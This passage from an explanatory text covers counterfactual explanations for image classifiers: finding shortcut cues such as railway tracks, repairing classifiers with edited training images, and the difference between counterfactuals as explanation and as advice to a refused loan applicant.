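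For freight cars, the top direction changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the class. Railway tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came next. Other researchers had already identified graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the shortcut involving tracks was new. The edited pictures showed that the track direction represented a central view down a receding track, often without any car in it, and the classifier labelled such empty tracks "freight car".

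To repair the classifier, a person looks at examples of each direction and marks the misleading directions. The program then adds the edited pictures for those directions to the training data with the labels of the original photographs. If adding tracks made the classifier label a passenger car a "freight car", the classifier learns to label the edited picture a passenger car. Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and averaged the results, so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones.

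| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number in an artificial image | Another number | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Background | 57% | 64% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Freight or passenger car | Railway tracks | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The freight-car improvement is too small to show much by itself. The test included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the classifier had made one mistake in each group. Classifying one more freight car correctly would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points, more than the reported improvement. The first author also decided which directions were misleading. The other three tasks are better evidence that the repair works, because the classifiers had more errors to correct or the researchers had planted the cue.

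The edits were often far from minimal. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the edits for tracks often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails. If the car disappears as tracks appear, the flip doesn't show which change caused it, and a picture of an empty track may enter the training data labelled "passenger car". This matters less for finding the fault, because an engineer who sees the same view down a track in dozens of flipped pictures has a good reason to investigate it and can then test the tracks separately with further queries.

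Validity is also a poor measure of how much a counterfactual helps with repair, and even a flip that is stable under retraining may not be useful to an engineer. On the blond-hair task, DiDAE's counterfactuals flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its retrained copy for only 58.9% of images, far fewer than SCE's. But repair with DiDAE's counterfactuals produced an average gain of 35.5, compared with 23.4 in a single run with SCE's, because the classifier learned nothing about hair from SCE's masks and textures. On a simpler task with coloured squares, SCE's counterfactuals worked better for repair, with a gain of 90.6 against 77.0 for DiDAE's.

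DiDAE doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so an auditor who can get scores from a black box could do the ranking. The repair, however, is usually up to the owner.

### Advice without an explanation, and the reverse

A counterfactual can be good advice even if it explains the decision poorly. A financial adviser who had never heard of this lender could tell the refused applicant to earn 60 and clear her debt. The advice would work here and at most other lenders. But she would learn nothing specific to this lender from it, just as she wouldn't from a counterfactual that many models accept, and she wouldn't find out that an income of 42 or a different postcode would have been enough. If she follows the advice and gets the loan, she may conclude that her debt was the problem, when clearing it alone would not have changed the decision.

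The reverse also happens. Suppose the lender's classifier has learned, by an accident of training, to refuse anyone whose application number ends in 7, and that it refused another applicant only for this reason. "With a number ending in 6, you would have been approved" is valid, minimal and faithful to how the classifier decides. It is useless as advice, because applicants can't choose their numbers and the change doesn't involve their finances. But the applicant would need this explanation to contest the refusal, and an engineer would need it to repair the classifier. A search limited to changes applicants can make would never find it.
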